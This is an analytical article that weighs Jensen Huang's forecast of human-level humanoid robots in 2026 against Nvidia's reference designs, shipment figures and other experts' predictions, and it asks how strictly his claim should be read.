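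Comments by Deepu Talla, Nvidia's vice president for robotics, make Huang's forecast even harder to reconcile with the others. On 9 November 2026, Talla told journalists in Seoul that general-purpose humanoids needed more research. He said the robot's brain was not yet good enough for very precise work with five fingers, and that it would need considerable further research and innovation (권서아, *엔비디아 부사장 "자율주행·이동로봇, 초기 상용화 진입…휴머노이드는 아직"*, 2026).

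Talla compared the industry to sprinters at the 1988 Seoul Olympics, who had to run a qualifying time before they could hope for a medal. In his view, self-driving cars and wheeled mobile robots had qualified, but general-purpose humanoids had not. He listed five things robots need before millions of them can go to work: accuracy across varied tasks, reliability when repeating them, safety, reasonable cost, and people's willingness to have robots around. Accuracy and reliability are part of a robot's ability, while the other three could keep an able robot from being widely used.

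Talla's remarks do support the order in which Huang expected robots to improve, with movement first and fine dexterity last. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), an Nvidia article from the same day, also supports this order. It describes robotics research shifting from walking to handling objects, with simulation now helping to teach robots to align gears, connect cables and assemble small parts. Huang's January forecast was right about the order but much too optimistic about fine dexterity.

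### Nvidia's reference humanoids

In 2026, Nvidia announced two humanoids that other companies build around its computers and software. Both are reference designs, which are standard machines that developers can use instead of assembling their own.

NVIDIA announced its Isaac GR00T humanoid robot reference design in Taiwan in June. The press release, dated 1 June, describes a Unitree H2 Plus body with five-fingered hands from Sharpa, a Singapore company, and a Jetson Thor computer (NVIDIA, 2026). Huang told the audience that the robot was six feet tall and weighed 150 pounds. Each hand has 25 degrees of freedom, a few more than the usual count for human fingers. The robot is intended for academic research, and planned users include Stanford and ETH Zurich. According to humanoid.guide's *NVIDIA announces Isaac GR00T humanoid robot reference design*, Unitree will supply it in late 2026, and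 its main benefit is that laboratories will be able to compare results on the same hardware.

The second, which Huang announced in Berlin in October, is the Agile ONE SN, made by the German company Agile Robots. It is 1.4 metres tall, weighs 40 kilograms and can lift 3 kilograms with each arm, according to 于雷's *英伟达扩展机器人平台，人形机器人参考平台计划明年初推出* (2026). Its hands have 20 degrees of freedom each and can sense touch. Agile says that having everything in one system cuts a developer's set-up time from weeks to days. The companies have yet to connect the robot to Nvidia's safety software.

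Huang said the reference humanoid being developed with Agile Robots would arrive in the first quarter of 2027 and should be an excellent starting point (每经网, *黄仁勋：与思灵机器人合作的人形机器人参考样机预计明年第一季度推出*, 2026). Agile's chief executive, Zhaopeng Chen, told Reuters, according to KSL, that the company planned to make 1,000 to 2,000 small humanoids in 2027.

The stronger evidence against the forecast is that Nvidia designed both machines for people who are still trying to teach humanoids useful skills. An arm that lifts 3 kilograms would also struggle with a full shopping bag. The 2027 release date doesn't by itself count against a forecast about 2026, because a company could demonstrate a human-level robot long before selling one.

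### What others predicted

Most other forecasts were about production or sales, which are easier to promise than ability. 刘 collected the Chinese and Tesla targets for 2026, and The Gentle Light reports the timetable that Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, gave at CES. The shipment figures in the last column come from Counterpoint Research unless otherwise noted.

| Forecast | Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
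|---|---|---|
| Rodney Brooks, January 2018 | Dexterous robot hands generally available no earlier than 2030 | Holding, if "dexterous" means skilled and not just many-jointed |
| Elon Musk, July 2024 | "Genuinely useful" humanoids at work inside Tesla in 2025 and, he hoped, in high production for other companies in 2026 | First part wrong; no sign of the second |
| Elon Musk, January 2026 | Optimus on sale to the public by the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
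| Robert Playter, January 2026 | Robots in factories around 2028–2030, affordable for consumers later | Not yet due; Hyundai plans regular use of Atlas in 2028 |
| Yann LeCun, January 2026 | No maker knows how to make humanoids intelligent enough for useful work | No date; partly right |
| IFR, May 2026 | No mass adoption in homes in the near or medium term | Holding, but no exact date |
| China's industry ministry, 2026 | More than 100,000 robots built in China in 2026 | Depends on whose count is right |
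| Unitree, 2026 | 20,000 robots shipped in 2026 | About 11,200 by the end of September |
| Tesla, 2026 | Capacity for more than 2,000 robots a week by the end of the year | Due this month; no production robots disclosed by the second-quarter call |
| Counterpoint Research, August 2026 | More than 50,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2026 | More than 38,000 by the end of September, so on course |

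Musk's 2024 forecast, which he posted on X, was specific enough to check, and the first part was wrong by his later account of the robots at Fremont. His new date for public sales is also clear, but his record on the previous date is a reason to doubt it.

Unitree's target is the easiest to check. To meet it, the company would have to ship about 8,800 humanoids between October and December, roughly twice its third-quarter total. That looks unlikely but possible, since UBTECH tripled its shipments in a similar time.

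The ministry gave a clear number, but the industry has no agreed way of counting robots. On Counterpoint's figures, Chinese makers would need a fourth quarter about four times as large as the whole world's third quarter to reach it. On the Chinese industry committee's much higher count, which put the first half at 40,000, they would need to make only 50% more in the second half than in the first. The ministry could therefore declare success while the research firms report a large miss. Output also includes unsold robots.

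Tesla's target is for capacity, so the company could meet it even if the production line were mostly idle. At 2,000 robots a week, the line could make about 104,000 a year, nearly three times what the whole industry shipped in the first nine months of 2026.

Playter's forecast compares more usefully with Huang's because it came at the same show and concerned real work. He ran a company with one of the most capable humanoids in the world and had as much reason as anyone to encourage customers, yet he expected factory use two to four years after the year Huang named for human-level ability. Both forecasts could be right if ability came well before deployment. Playter's is also somewhat loose, because a handful of robots in one Hyundai plant might satisfy it.

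The critics' claims were also vague. LeCun's claim at Davos has no date, and whether it is right depends on what "useful" means. Digit's work with 100,000 totes was useful, but the poor results on unfamiliar tasks are much what he would expect. Brooks's 2018 prediction has a firm date, but "dexterous" is ambiguous. Chinese companies already sell thousands of hands a year that they call dexterous, so a hostile reader could say the prediction has failed. Brooks presumably meant hands that can do skilled work, which are still rare outside laboratories.

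Forecasting sites try to avoid such arguments by writing a test into the question, but nobody attached one to Huang's answer. A long-running Metaculus question about when general AI will arrive includes a physical task: a robot has to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from instructions written for people. The robot doesn't have to be a humanoid, and assembling one model car wouldn't establish human-level ability, but two people who disagree about robots could at least agree on whether the car was finished.

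### Whether robots should look like people

Some critics think Huang was asked the wrong question. Constellation Research reported that its analyst Esteban Kolsky called humanoids "the worst possible path we can take" and blamed Hollywood for their appeal. If he is right, comparing a robot with a person is not a helpful way to judge it.

The market for robots that don't need legs or a head gives this view a good deal of support. Talla told the journalists in Seoul that factories and warehouses had installed about ten times as many wheeled mobile robots over the past year as in the year before. He also thought robot arms that pick up and move goods were ready for early commercial use.

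Defenders of humanoids reply that workplaces are built for human bodies. Shelves are at arm height, drills have triggers, doors have handles, and older buildings have stairs. A human-shaped robot could in principle use all of these, so its owner wouldn't have to rebuild anything or buy a separate machine for each job. *英伟达升级 Isaac 机器人平台，联合思灵推出人形参考平台 Agile ONE SN* (杨, 2026) gives Nvidia's version of the argument, which is that a general-purpose humanoid has to learn many tasks and adapt to the places where people live and work. Nvidia presents this as both the attraction of humanoids and the central difficulty.

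The reply is more convincing for hands than for legs. Factories and warehouses mostly have level floors, because people push trolleys and drive forklifts there, and the year's best full-shift result came from the G2, which has wheels. Legs matter more in homes and on building sites. In his 2025 essay, Brooks predicted that within about 15 years there would be plenty of robots called humanoids, but with wheels for feet and, in some cases, more or fewer than two arms.

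This dispute has more bearing on how important the forecast is than on whether it was right. Huang was answering a question about humanoids, so the success of wheeled carts doesn't make his answer correct. But if humanoids miss the date, that won't mean robots in general are failing.

### The lenient and strict readings

Huang's defenders can point out that the question named no task, group of people or success rate, and that he answered it in two words, "this year." He also said in the same session that hands were very hard, which suggests he was not promising a finished product. Humanoids then improved about as fast as an optimist could have hoped. The best sprinters more than doubled their speed in a year, shipments roughly quadrupled, and robots learned some tasks from spoken coaching. Huang was right if he meant that people would be astonished by what robots could do in 2026.

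The first reason to hold Huang to his words is that he gave a date when he could have said "a few years", as he had in March 2025 and more or less did again ten weeks after CES. He could also have limited the claim to walking, or to the laboratory. The vagueness of the question only partly excuses him, because as head of the industry's main supplier he knew far more about the state of the technology than the person asking.

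Huang also had a financial interest in the forecast. He told the podcast BG2 in October that physical AI brought Nvidia more than $10 billion last year and another $10 billion in the first half of this year, according to 砺石商业评论's *最新深度访谈，黄仁勋透露了哪些关键信息？* (2026). He added that if the full year came to $20 billion, his earlier expectation of $100 billion would be too low. Nvidia has also invested in the humanoid makers Figure and Neura, as Parekh describes, so it gains from enthusiasm about robots as both an investor and a supplier.

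Nvidia's financial interest in humanoids is easy to exaggerate. Parekh puts physical AI at about $10 billion of the company's roughly $303 billion in annual revenue, or 3%, and much of that comes from cars. Nvidia didn't need a bold claim about humanoids to have a good year, and Huang's optimism was probably sincere. But he also readily named much later dates for robot butlers, which suggests that he had not thought hard about what "human-level" would require.

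The case for judging the forecast strictly is stronger. Huang never claimed that one robot would do everything a person can, so a generous reader can fairly excuse him from that test. But he also talked about factory jobs and fingers in the same session, which makes it much harder to read "human-level ability" as running speed alone.
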